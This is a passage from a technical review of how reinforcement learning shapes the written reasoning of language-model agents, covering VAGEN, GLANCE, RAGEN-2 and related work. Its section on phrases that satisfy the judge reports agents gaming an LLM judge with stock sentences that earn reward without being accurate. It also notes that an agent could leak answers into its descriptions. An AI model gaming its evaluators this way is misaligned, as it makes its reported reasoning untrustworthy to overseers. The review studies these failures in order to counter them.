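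*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* found that reasoning can also get longer in agents during training. In browser games, the average length of the agent's reasoning per step rose for a time, gradually fell, and later rose again. The report links the rises to harder levels introduced during training, and the falls to the agent's growing familiarity with them. Over the course of training, the agent's average score on 15 games rose from 44% to 60% of the human level. On ordinary computer tasks, the same model's reasoning became steadily shorter while its rewards increased. The report suggests that once the model can predict the right click, it gets the reward without further deliberation.

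This pattern resembles the cycle in the thought MDP, repeated at each level of difficulty. It is evidence against the idea that multi-turn training always shortens reasoning, since the games had many turns and the reasoning still got longer when the task became harder. The evidence for the link to difficulty is the timing of the rises and falls, and a run that stayed at one level throughout would test the link more directly.

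## October 2025: prescribing what the reasoning must contain

RAGEN's agents could write anything in the reasoning block, and most of that text disappeared during training. Many of the same researchers then tried prescribing what the block must contain. In VAGEN, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, to fill in labelled fields before each action. One field describes the current state and another predicts the next state. They compared this format with free reasoning and with no reasoning.

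VAGEN's agents see pictures, so they have to work out where things are before they can plan, which a text grid doesn't require. Some pictures also show only part of the scene. The agent has to use the picture, $o_t$, to form an estimate, $\hat s_t$, of the true state, $s_t$. To plan, it also needs an estimate, $\hat s_{t+1}$, of the state that will follow its action. Researchers call knowledge of how things are and how actions change them a *world model*. VAGEN's fields make the agent write down both estimates.

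### The same turn in five formats

The table shows a made-up example of one turn in the four-move Sokoban puzzle from the start of the article. VAGEN allows at most three moves per turn, so the last push comes in the next turn. In real replies, each field has its own pair of tags.

| Format (name in VAGEN) | Reasoning block | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (NoThink) | (empty) | Up, Left, Up |
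| Free reasoning (FreeThink) | "The box has to go up and then right, so I push it up and walk round to its left." | Up, Left, Up |
| State (StateEstimation) | *Observation:* "The box is directly above the player. The target is above and to the right of the box." *Reasoning:* "I push the box up and walk round to its left." | Up, Left, Up |
| Prediction (TransitionModeling) | *Reasoning:* "I push the box up and walk round to its left." *Prediction:* "The player will be left of the box, and the box left of the target." | Up, Left, Up |
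| Combined (WorldModeling) | *Observation*, *Reasoning* and *Prediction*, as above | Up, Left, Up |

The state and prediction formats keep a field for ordinary reasoning, so an agent using either one can still plan. (Simplified templates in a blog post from Stanford AI Lab leave that field out.)

A reply can earn the full format reward by including every field, even if the fields contain very little information. In one such sample from Wang and colleagues, the model describes a box to the player's right and a target to the left of the box. It reasons that the player needs to push the box to the target, predicts that the player will do so, and chooses Up, Down, Left.

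### Results by task

Wang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each format and task, using PPO with a reward for the task and a small one for the format. Besides Sokoban and FrozenLake, there were three new tasks:

- In Navigation, the agent moves through simulated rooms with a first-person view and has to get close to an object, such as a lamp.
- In PrimitiveSkill, it controls a simulated robot arm with commands to pick, place or push at given coordinates. The prompt lists the positions of the objects, but the agent must work out from the picture which object is at which position.
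- In SVG Reconstruction, it writes drawing code that reproduces an image.

The scores are success rates, except for SVG Reconstruction, where they measure how similar the two images are.

| Task | Untrained model | No reasoning | Free reasoning | State | Prediction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| FrozenLake | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
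| Navigation | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| PrimitiveSkill | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| SVG Reconstruction | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Overall | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The effect of reasoning varied widely between tasks, which the overall scores don't show. On Sokoban, agents scored the same with and without free reasoning, which agrees with RAGEN's result on the text version. Scores on SVG Reconstruction also differed little between formats. All the evidence that reasoning beats no reasoning comes from the other three tasks, where the no-reasoning agent scored almost nothing.

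Adding fields did not always help. The prediction format scored 16 points lower on Sokoban than no reasoning at all, but it did best on FrozenLake. The state format beat free reasoning on Navigation but failed completely on PrimitiveSkill. Wang and colleagues suggest that describing the scene matters most for navigation, while predicting the result matters most for handling objects. The combined format had no such failures, which accounts for much of its lead.

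That lead also depends on a few test cases. PrimitiveSkill consists of four jobs, and every score on each job is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests eight test cases per job. On the drawer job, free reasoning scored 0.00 and the combined format 0.88, which accounts for half of the overall difference between 0.67 and 0.76. A gap between zero and seven out of eight is too large to be luck in the test cases, but it could come from a lucky or unlucky training run, and the table doesn't include the spread between runs. There is some sign that runs vary, because another table in the paper lists the free-reasoning agent's Sokoban score as 0.43 instead of 0.57.

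The Stanford post also reports gains over no reasoning of 12% for free reasoning, 18% for state, 20% for prediction and 25% for combined. These figures don't match the post's own table of scores, in which free reasoning scores more than twice as high as no reasoning, and the state format scores lower than free reasoning.

### Does a score of zero show that the agent needed to reason?

Wang and colleagues take the scores of zero on Navigation and PrimitiveSkill as a sign that explicit reasoning is important in tasks with many turns. But an agent can also score zero because it had no early successes to learn from. If it succeeds by chance once in 1,000 attempts, 88% of the 128-attempt batches used here would contain no successes.

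Several results favour this second explanation. The state-format agent wrote reasoning and still scored 0.00 on PrimitiveSkill, so reasoning did not prevent a zero. The training algorithm mattered as much as the format did. Wang and colleagues trained agents in the combined format with other algorithms:

| Algorithm, all with the combined format | Navigation | PrimitiveSkill | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
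| PPO that also trains on the environment's tokens | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| GRPO | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| PPO with one advantage for the whole turn | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| VAGEN's basic PPO | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Whether trained with GRPO or turn-level PPO, the PrimitiveSkill agents solved every case of one task (lining up cubes) and none of the other three. This all-or-nothing pattern seems more likely to come from learning that started on some tasks and not others than from too little reasoning.

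The results on the two grid games are also hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning was necessary. FrozenLake and Sokoban have the same four moves, turn limit and reward for success, and the untrained model solves 14% of each. Planning is harder in Sokoban, yet the no-reasoning agent learned Sokoban and ended up at 0.09 on FrozenLake. If it needed written reasoning to read a position from a picture, it should have struggled with both games.

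The zero on Navigation is even stranger. An agent succeeds there by getting within 1.5 units of the object. In the examples Wang and colleagues print, the object is often straight ahead and less than 2.6 units away, and each step forward covers half a unit, so an agent that only walked forward should sometimes succeed. The agent was probably repeating some useless behavior or writing commands that the parser rejected.

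Two controls would help settle the question. The simpler one is to run the untrained model without reasoning and count its successes, because the untrained scores in the table come from prompts that asked for reasoning. A stronger control would take successful trajectories from the combined-format agent, delete the reasoning, and train a fresh model to imitate the actions before reinforcement learning begins. If that agent reached about 0.8 on Navigation without reasoning, then reasoning had mattered mainly for getting learning started. The case that reasoning is necessary would be much stronger if the agent stayed near zero despite good examples. RAGEN's imitation experiment, in which a model solved most Sokoban puzzles without reasoning, gives reason to expect that some of the gap would close.

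### Words, symbols or coordinates

The two new fields can hold a sentence, a small map or a list of positions. Wang and colleagues trained combined-format agents with each:

- *Plain language*: "The player is below the box."
- *Symbols*: a text grid like the one RAGEN's agents receive.
- *Structured coordinates*: a dictionary, such as player (4, 2), box (3, 2), target (3, 1).

| Representation | Sokoban | FrozenLake | PrimitiveSkill |
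|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Symbols | 0.49 | 0.49 | not tested |
| Structured coordinates | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

In the grid games, the agent gets only a picture and has to estimate coordinates from it. A model this small often gets them wrong, and a precise but wrong position is worse for planning than a vague but true statement such as "the box is above the player". In PrimitiveSkill, the prompt already lists the coordinates, so the agent only has to copy them and attach the right names.

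These results suggest that an agent should describe the state in a form it can fill in correctly. VAGEN's abstract calls structured formats essential for precise manipulation, but these figures don't support that. The gap between 0.91 and 0.94 is a single test case if there were 32, and the plain-language example in the PrimitiveSkill prompt also includes coordinates. The paper also calls symbols the least effective format, but on Sokoban they beat structured coordinates by 21 points.

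### Rewarding accurate descriptions

Because the fields have labels, software can extract their contents and compare them with the simulator's record of the true state. Wang and colleagues first tried CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, but it missed fine differences in position. They then used a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, as a judge. For Sokoban, the simulator turns its record into sentences such as "box0 is above and at the same column as the player", and the language model checks whether the agent's description agrees with them.

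The reward for the reasoning in turn $t$ is

$$r_t^{\text{reason}} = \beta_s\, m(\hat s_t, s_t) + \beta_w\, m(\hat s_{t+1}, s_{t+1}),$$

where $m$ is the degree of match, from 0 to 1, and both weights are 0.5. The total for the turn, $r_t$, is this amount plus the format reward and the task reward.

A Sokoban agent that describes and predicts correctly therefore earns 1.5 per turn, including 0.5 for format. Over the three turns allowed, it earns 4.5 even if it never solves the puzzle, compared with 10 for solving it. These per-turn rewards give the agent something to learn from before it first solves a puzzle.

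Like GTR's corrector, the judge has information that the agent lacks, but it scores the text instead of rewriting it. The method therefore needs an environment whose true state is available during training. A simulator can supply this, but a live website or a real kitchen usually can't. The judging also used about 23 million tokens for each of the two grid games.

### Assigning credit by turn and then by token

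VAGEN's basic version adds up all the task rewards and attaches them to the last token of the trajectory. If the new reward arrived in the same way, an agent that described the first picture correctly and the third one wrongly would get one total for both. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate advantages at two levels, a method they call Bi-Level GAE. (GAE, or generalized advantage estimation, is the usual way of computing advantages in PPO.)

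The calculation starts with whole turns. Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction, at the end of the agent's reply in turn $t$, of the reward still to come. The surprise in that turn is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

and the turn's advantage adds a share of the advantage of the turn after it:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, A_{t+1}.$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back credit is passed to earlier steps. Suppose a failed attempt has two turns, with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The agent earns 1.5 in the first turn for an accurate description and prediction, and 0.5 in the second only for correct formatting. The critic predicted 2.0 at the first turn and 1.2 at the second.

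| Turn | Reward | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 1.2 − 2.0 = +0.7 | 0.7 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = +0.35 |

Unlike with GRPO, the two turns get different advantages, and the accurate one's is positive even though the attempt failed.

Within each turn, a similar calculation then runs backwards through the tokens:

$$A_{t,i} = \delta_{t,i} + \gamma_{\text{token}}\lambda_{\text{token}}\, A_{t,i+1}.$$

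The token-level surprise $\delta_{t,i}$ depends on the KL penalty and on how the critic's prediction changes from one token to the next. The turn's advantage enters at the last token of the reply and propagates backward. The reward for a correct description therefore also reaches the action tokens, even when the action is a bad move. The method separates credit between turns, but within a turn only the critic's predictions can distinguish the reasoning from the action.

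With both additions, the agent's overall score rose from 0.76 to 0.82. GPT-5, which had no training on these tasks, scored 0.75.

| Task | Combined format only | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| FrozenLake | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Navigation | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| PrimitiveSkill | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SVG Reconstruction (two-level credit only) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.82 |

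Sokoban accounts for 60% of the gain. Wang and colleagues cite PrimitiveSkill as evidence that the additions help agents cope with new scenes, because the two versions did about equally well in training but the version with the additions did better in the test. If there were 32 test cases, that difference is two cases. The Sokoban gain is more reliable, and it was even larger for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score rose from 0.63 to 0.92. The score for InternVL3-2B, a smaller model from another family, rose only from 0.36 to 0.39.

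Training curves for the separate parts suggest that each contributes. The reward for accurate descriptions consistently improved on the basic version. Two-level credit sometimes helped a great deal but made training unstable where rewards were sparse or inaccurate. With free reasoning and no judge, it raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.62 in one test and left it at 0.43 in the other, Sokoban. So the full system's large gain on Sokoban probably needed the judged descriptions.

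### Uniform wording and phrases that satisfy the judge

As training went on, the agents' replies became shorter and more alike, and their entropy fell steadily, both with and without the reward for accurate descriptions. Early in training, a Navigation agent might mention the table, the trash can beside it and the smooth floor. Later it wrote "I will move forward-left to reach the pot" in one scene and "I will move forward-right to reach the lamp" in another.

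Uniform wording may not be a loss, since the next action depends on the direction, and the direction was right in both of those scenes. But in two late replies from Sokoban, the predicted push could not have moved the box to the target. One reply predicts that the player will move left and push the box left to the target, and the other predicts the same with "right" in place of "left". In both cases, the simulator's record has the target directly above the box.

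Some agents also found phrases that the judge would accept in many situations. The clearest example comes from FrozenLake, where the goal is pictured as a gift. Late in training, the agent often wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift". Wang and colleagues show the agent writing this on a turn when the player did reach the gift, and on another that ended with the gift still above and to the right of the player.

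The judge's instructions help to explain why this earned reward. Any prediction counts as correct if the player is at the goal after the move, and Sokoban has a similar rule for a box on its target. An agent that wins often can therefore collect the prediction reward with one fixed sentence, and as its play improves, the judge marks that sentence correct more often without any change in the reasoning. The judge also accepts incomplete directions. One worked example in its Sokoban prompt approves "above the player" for a box that is above and to the right. The instructions for Navigation are stricter. They reject predictions such as "closer to" or "near" and require a direction that matches the record.

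This gaming was most noticeable in agents trained with two-level credit, probably because a method that assigns rewards more precisely also reinforces loopholes more precisely. FrozenLake, where the agents' reasoning was most erratic, was also one of the tasks that gained least from the additions. Its prompt describes the ice as slippery even though slipping is switched off, which probably didn't help.

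To make the reward harder to game, Wang and colleagues had the judge, a language model, convert the agent's text into a dictionary instead of giving a verdict. Ordinary code then compares the dictionary with the true state using the F1 score. Suppose the true state has three relations. An agent that states two of them correctly has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, for an F1 of 0.8. If one of its two statements is wrong, F1 drops to 0.4. The code also keeps a list of the agent's most frequent sentences. The agent loses 0.1 when a reply uses one of these and has an F1 below 0.7, so it isn't penalized for repeating accurate descriptions.

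The penalty is small compared with the reward it protects. If the F1 score sets the degree of match, a stock sentence that scores 0.4 earns 0.2 and loses 0.1, leaving the agent with a net gain of 0.1. Wang and colleagues describe the penalty but don't report scores for agents trained with and without it.

### Other ways to reward labelled reasoning

Another approach rewards what the agent does after a labelled piece of reasoning. A few months before VAGEN, *RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had agents tag their reasoning as planning, exploration or reflection, among other kinds. Fixed rules then reward actions that help solve the problem, so no language model has to judge the text. This reward is combined with the one for the final outcome. In tests on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 83.6% of the hardest unseen tasks.

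*RLVMR* attributes its gains to better reasoning, citing fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors. Better reasoning could produce these changes in behaviour, but an agent could also learn to stop repeating itself while the text under the "reflection" tag stayed as empty as before. Although rules about actions are hard to satisfy with a stock phrase, satisfying them is weak evidence that the text is true.

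A later method keeps VAGEN's three fields and adds a reward for predictions that turn out to be wrong. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *What You Think is What You See*, argue that an agent rewarded only for accuracy can learn to describe a dead end perfectly without ever trying another route. Their system, GLANCE, pays the agent extra for reaching situations that it failed to predict. It takes the language model's internal state at the end of the prediction field, converts it into a vector $\hat y$ of the kind the vision system uses, and compares this with the vector $y$ for the picture that actually comes next:

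$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \frac{\hat y}{\|\hat y\|} - \frac{y}{\|y\|} \right\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\hat y, y).$$

The value is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 2 when they are unrelated. The agent receives a multiple of this value as a reward, while separate updates train the vision system and the converter to reduce it. Something that surprises the agent should therefore earn less reward later. In practice, the converter learned so quickly that the reward disappeared, so GLANCE resets the converter whenever the error stops changing.

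Li and colleagues tested the addition in three training set-ups, all with the combined format and the same 3-billion-parameter model.

| Set-up | Sokoban, without → with | PrimitiveSkill, without → with | Overall, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAGEN's basic version | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.91 → 0.94 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
| VAGEN with both additions | 0.79 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| Turn-level PPO | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.25 → 0.66 | 0.58 → 0.69 |

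(The paper prints 0.55 for turn-level PPO without the addition, but its five task scores average 0.58.)

The last row helps explain VAGEN's zeros. With turn-level PPO, the agent scored 0.00 on both placing and stacking objects. With GLANCE and the same reasoning format, it scored 1.00 on placing and 0.63 on stacking. The agents that scored zero had lacked help in learning, possibly in the form of more exploration. The comparison can't show that exploration alone made the difference, because GLANCE also gives the vision system extra training.

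It also can't show that the written predictions improved. The internal state at the end of the prediction field depends on everything before it, including the picture and the plan, so that state could contain a good forecast of the next picture even if the words in the field were vague.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, add a field that looks backwards. At the start of each turn, the agent states which action would best explain the change from the previous state to the current one. To turn this into a reward, the model scores every possible action as an explanation, and the agent receives the margin between the action it took and the best alternative:

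$$r_t = \frac{v(a_t) - \max_{a \neq a_t} v(a)}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}},$$

where $v(a)$ is the score of action $a$ and the denominator is the width of the scoring scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, suppose a Sokoban agent moves up, and Up scores 8 as an explanation while the next best action scores 3. The reward is 0.5. If the agent walks into a wall and nothing changes, Up may score 4 and another move 6, for a reward of −0.2. The agent thus learns to avoid moves that have no visible effect. Average success on the four tasks rose from 8% to 81%, though that is the effect of the whole training method and not of the new field alone.

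During scoring, the model sees only the two state descriptions and the list of actions, so it can't copy the answer from the history. But the agent wrote both descriptions, and it could raise its reward by revealing the answer in the second one, for example by mentioning that the player has just moved up. The full version of the method therefore also uses an outside judge, as VAGEN does, to check the descriptions.

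## April 2026: measuring whether reasoning depends on the situation

VAGEN's judge could tell whether a description was true only because the simulator supplied the true state. *RAGEN-2*, by many of the same researchers, aims to measure whether an agent's reasoning changes when its situation changes. This is a weaker property than truth, but measuring it doesn't require the true state.

Researchers often monitor reasoning during training through its entropy, which measures how much the agent varies what it writes. High entropy can look healthy even when the reasoning doesn't depend on the situation. Suppose a Sokoban agent has learned a hundred ways to write "I should move the box carefully towards the target" and picks one at random for every puzzle. Its entropy is high, but nobody could tell from a reply which puzzle the agent was solving. The team calls this *template collapse*. Low entropy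 is also ambiguous, since the agent may have settled on the right plan.

### Two kinds of variety

Let $X$ be everything in the agent's context just before it reasons, and let $Z$ be the reasoning block it then writes. Four steps split the variety in $Z$ into two parts.

1. Pool the blocks from all situations. The overall probability of a block $z$ is its average probability across situations, $p(z)=\sum_x P(x)\,\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$.
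2. For a block written in situation $x$, compare its probability there with its overall probability: $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}{p(z)} = \log \pi_\theta(z\mid x) - \log p(z)$. This is positive if the block fits its own situation better than it fits situations in general.
3. Average over situations and blocks. The left side becomes the *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much a block reveals about the situation it came from. On the right, $\log \pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ averages to $-H(Z\mid X)$, where $H(Z\mid X)$ is the entropy within a single situation, and $-\log p(z)$ averages to $H(Z)$, the entropy of the whole pool.
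4. Rearrange:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

The usual entropy monitors track $H(Z\mid X)$, which can stay high while $I(X;Z)$ falls to zero. The researchers distinguish four regimes, which the table illustrates with two equally common puzzles and four possible sentences, A to D. Where the agent has two sentences for a puzzle, it picks one at random.

| Regime | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | $H(Z\mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z)$ |
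|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | A or B | C or D | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Template collapse | A or B | A or B | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Compressed reasoning | always A | always C | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Low-entropy collapse | always A | always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy within a puzzle does not distinguish diverse reasoning from template collapse. Pooled entropy does, but it does not distinguish template collapse from compressed reasoning. Only mutual information shows in every row whether the agent responds to the puzzle.

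Compressed reasoning varies little for a given puzzle, and it can also be very short. An agent that writes "push right" for one puzzle and "push up" for another has kept everything that differs between them. The researchers call this kind of reasoning overly deterministic and prefer diverse reasoning, but it is hard to see what is wrong with it when a puzzle has one good plan.

Reasoning can also collapse partially. *RAGEN-2* proves that if an agent uses fixed templates a fraction $\alpha$ of the time and otherwise reasons as before, the mutual information between its input and its reasoning falls to at most $(1-\alpha)$ times its previous value. For example, an agent that uses templates a fifth of the time loses at least a fifth of that mutual information.

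### Scoring each block under every prompt

Nobody can list every block that an agent might write, so the researchers estimate the mutual information from a sample. Each round of training produces $G$ reasoning blocks for each of $P$ prompts. The model then calculates how probable each block would have been under every prompt in the batch, including the prompts that did not produce it. Let $L_{i,k,j}$ be the log-likelihood of the $k$-th block from prompt $i$ under prompt $j$, and let $n$ be the number of tokens in the block. Two scores follow:

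$$\text{matched} = \frac{L_{i,k,i}}{n}, \qquad \text{marginal} = \frac{1}{n}\log\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} e^{L_{i,k,j}}\Big).$$

The matched score uses the block's own prompt, and the marginal score uses the average probability over all the prompts. The mutual information estimate is the average of the matched score minus the marginal score.

Take two prompts and one block from each, one token long. If each block has a log-likelihood of −1 under its own prompt and −3 under the other, the marginal score is

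$$\log\frac{e^{-1}+e^{-3}}{2} = \log\frac{0.368+0.050}{2} \approx -1.57,$$

and the estimate is $-1-(-1.57)=0.57$. If each block has a log-likelihood of −1 under both prompts, the marginal score is also −1 and the estimate is 0. The block would have been just as likely whichever puzzle the agent saw.

A simpler measure, *retrieval accuracy*, is the share of blocks that score highest under their own prompt. It is 100% in the first case and falls to chance under complete template collapse, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts. The team also uses a version of the estimate that divides by the spread of scores in the batch and smooths the result over time.

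Dividing by length means the per-token estimate can rise just because the reasoning gets shorter. A block's own prompt is one of the $P$ prompts in the average, so matched minus marginal can never exceed $\log P / n$ for a block of $n$ tokens. With eight prompts, that limit is about 0.10 for a block of 20 tokens and 0.01 for a block of 200. Retrieval accuracy avoids this problem because it compares scores for the same block.

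None of these measures checks whether the reasoning is true. An agent that confused left and right in every description could still get perfect retrieval accuracy. After the first turn, the context also contains the agent's own earlier reasoning, so a block might fit its context best only because it repeats an earlier phrase. Some versions of the measure use only the first turn, where this can't happen.

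### Why reasoning might lose touch with the input

The researchers trace template collapse to prompts on which the agent's attempts all earn similar rewards. They divide each update into a task gradient, which comes from the advantages, and a regularization gradient, which comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. When rewards hardly differ, the task gradient is weak, but the KL and entropy terms keep their full strength, and neither encourages reasoning specific to the puzzle. By this account, the reasoning stays fluent and varied but drifts towards phrases that fit any input.

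A short proof supports the part about the task gradient. Let $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ be the direction that makes an attempt more likely. The task gradient for prompt $x$ is the average of $A\,s$. If $A$ is the reward minus the average reward for that prompt, then the average of $A^2$ is the variance of the reward, written $\text{RV}(x)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\text{RV}(x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2}.$$

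If a win earns 1 and a loss 0, the first factor is 0.5 when the agent wins half the time, 0.22 when it wins one time in twenty, and 0 when it never wins. Because this is only an upper limit, it rules out a strong task gradient when rewards barely vary but doesn't guarantee a useful one when they vary a lot. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the first factor but amplifies noise. The researchers prove that this noise has a lower limit proportional to $1/\text{RV}(x)$.

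To test the idea, they ranked the Sokoban prompts in each round by reward variance, divided them into quarters, and trained four agents, each on only one quarter. All four started from Qwen2.5-3B, the model used in most of these experiments.

| Prompts used | Reward variance | Puzzles solved | Input dependence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
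| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Input dependence falls steadily from the top quarter to the bottom, but success drops only once, between the second and third quarters. The paper describes both as falling steadily. The drop in success is 8.8 points, or about four standard errors with 512 test puzzles, so it is unlikely to be chance variation in the test. Entropy is nearly as high in the worst quarter as in the best, which supports the claim that entropy can miss the problem.

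The experiment is good evidence that agents learn more from prompts with mixed results. It is weaker evidence that the KL and entropy terms cause the damage, because all four agents were trained with the same settings and only the prompts differed. Low-variance prompts are also different puzzles, mostly ones the agent nearly always fails or nearly always solves. A more direct test would train on the lowest-variance quarter of prompts with both terms switched off, to see whether the reasoning still stopped depending on the input.

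Other results count against blaming those terms. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *RAGEN-v2*, an earlier draft of the same paper, plot the task gradient on a scale that runs to 24 for PPO and 9 for GRPO, and the regularization gradient on a scale that stops at 0.1. Their caption also notes that substantial task gradients remain when reward variance is near zero, though these carry almost no useful information. The larger disturbance in such updates would then be random noise in the task gradient itself. (A small push that always goes the same way can still add up over hundreds of updates, while noise partly cancels.)

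The KL penalty is an unlikely cause of the loss of input dependence. Although it ignores the reward, it compares the agent's text with what the original model would write for the same prompt. If the original model's text depends on the puzzle, the penalty pulls the agent back towards text that does too. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* proves that an agent that stays close enough to the original model keeps nearly the same mutual information. In the training runs, input dependence fell sharply in the unfiltered baseline but held steady in a run with KL regularization and another with entropy regularization. The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause in theory, since it can add variety within each puzzle without adding differences between puzzles, but a moderate bonus evidently didn't reduce input dependence here.

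### Training only on prompts with mixed results

The remedy, *SNR-Aware Filtering* (SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio), does not depend on which kind of noise causes the harm. After each round of attempts, it ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. Suppose eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The total is 15 and the target is 13.5, so the filter keeps the first three, whose variances add up to 14. The filter can therefore discard most of the prompts even when the share is set at 90%. In one Sokoban experiment, it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8.

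StarPO-S, the filter in the first RAGEN study, kept a fixed fraction of the prompts however little they varied. The new filter keeps fewer prompts when the variance is concentrated in a few of them. It also made each training step 26% to 41% faster in the Sokoban timings, because the model trains on less text.

The table shows the best success rate during training, in percent, first without the filter and then with it. MetaMathQA is a set of mathematics problems that the agent can retry for half the reward. In Countdown, the agent has to write a formula that reaches a target number.

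| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 3 billion parameters | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO, 3 billion | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO, 3 billion | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, 3 billion | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |
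| PPO, 0.5 billion | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
| PPO, 7 billion | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |

The paper lists 40 such comparisons across all the models and algorithms. The filter raised the score in 30, lowered it in eight and made no difference in two. Many of the changes are too small to mean much, especially on Countdown, where most agents were already close to 100%. The gains on Sokoban are much more convincing, except with Dr. GRPO. A vision-language model playing FrozenLake from pictures improved even more, from 19.5% to 79.0%.

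The filter lowered GRPO's performance on FrozenLake by three points. The earlier draft listed this result as a gain of 2.3 points. The final version corrects that entry but still gives GRPO's average gain as 3.7 points, when it should be about 2.4.

The size of the benefit on Sokoban also depends on how the unfiltered agent spends its attempts. Every agent had 128 attempts per round, and the team tried dividing them in several ways:

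| Prompts × attempts at each | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 1 | 23.6% | (needs at least two attempts) |
| 64 × 2 | 18.8% | 27.3% |
| 32 × 4 | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| 8 × 16 | 15.6% | 23.6% |

The main results use 8 prompts with 16 attempts each, the division in which the unfiltered agent does worst. Spreading the attempts over 128 prompts without a filter worked as well as filtering with 8 prompts. The best filtered agent leads the best unfiltered one by 3.2 points, little more than one standard error. The filter helped in every division where it could run, but the increase from 12.9% to 28.9% overstates how much it adds to a well-chosen set-up.

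### When variance is only luck

Reward variance is a useful guide only if the differences in reward come from what the agent did. The researchers varied the randomness in FrozenLake from 0% to 100% random moves. As randomness increased, success and input dependence fell both with and without the filter. The filter gave a clear advantage when up to half the moves were random, but the advantage disappeared at 80% and above. With that much randomness, two identical plans can earn 1 and 0, so a prompt may show high reward variance even though the agent can learn nothing from it.

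The filter also needs some prompts to have much higher variance than others. One can check this by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. This ratio was above 1 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where it lowered performance by five points. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold, but the check takes only one batch of attempts.

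Luck can be measured separately. In *Thomson* (2026), a judge scored a language model's answers but gave the same answer different scores on different occasions. The model's developers estimated the variance due to regrading and subtracted it from the total, leaving the variance between answers. They call a ratio based on these variances an imperfect diagnostic, though it predicted which rewards the model would improve on. One could do the same in FrozenLake by replaying the same moves several times.

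Formatting can produce misleading variance too. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), which trains a model to convert pictures of documents into structured data, also chooses training prompts by reward variance. It checks how much of that variance comes only from some replies being valid JSON (a standard data format) and others not. An agent's format penalty could skew the filter in the same way.

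### How well input dependence predicts success

Across runs with different entropy, KL and filter settings, the best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The researchers conclude that mutual information predicts performance better than entropy, and that entropy's correlation with success has the wrong sign.

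The comparison favours mutual information, but +0.39 is a modest correlation. Its square is 0.15, so differences in input dependence account for about 15% of the variation in how the runs rank. The figure is also the highest among several related measures. Some of the runs differ in how strongly they filter, and filtering raised both success and input dependence, which alone would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. The correlations for entropy are so close to zero that it seems more uninformative than misleading.

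Individual runs show how much the two can differ. The table compares ways of choosing Sokoban prompts, with input dependence measured by retrieval accuracy at the point where each agent did best. A run counts as collapsed if its success rate ever fell below 1%.

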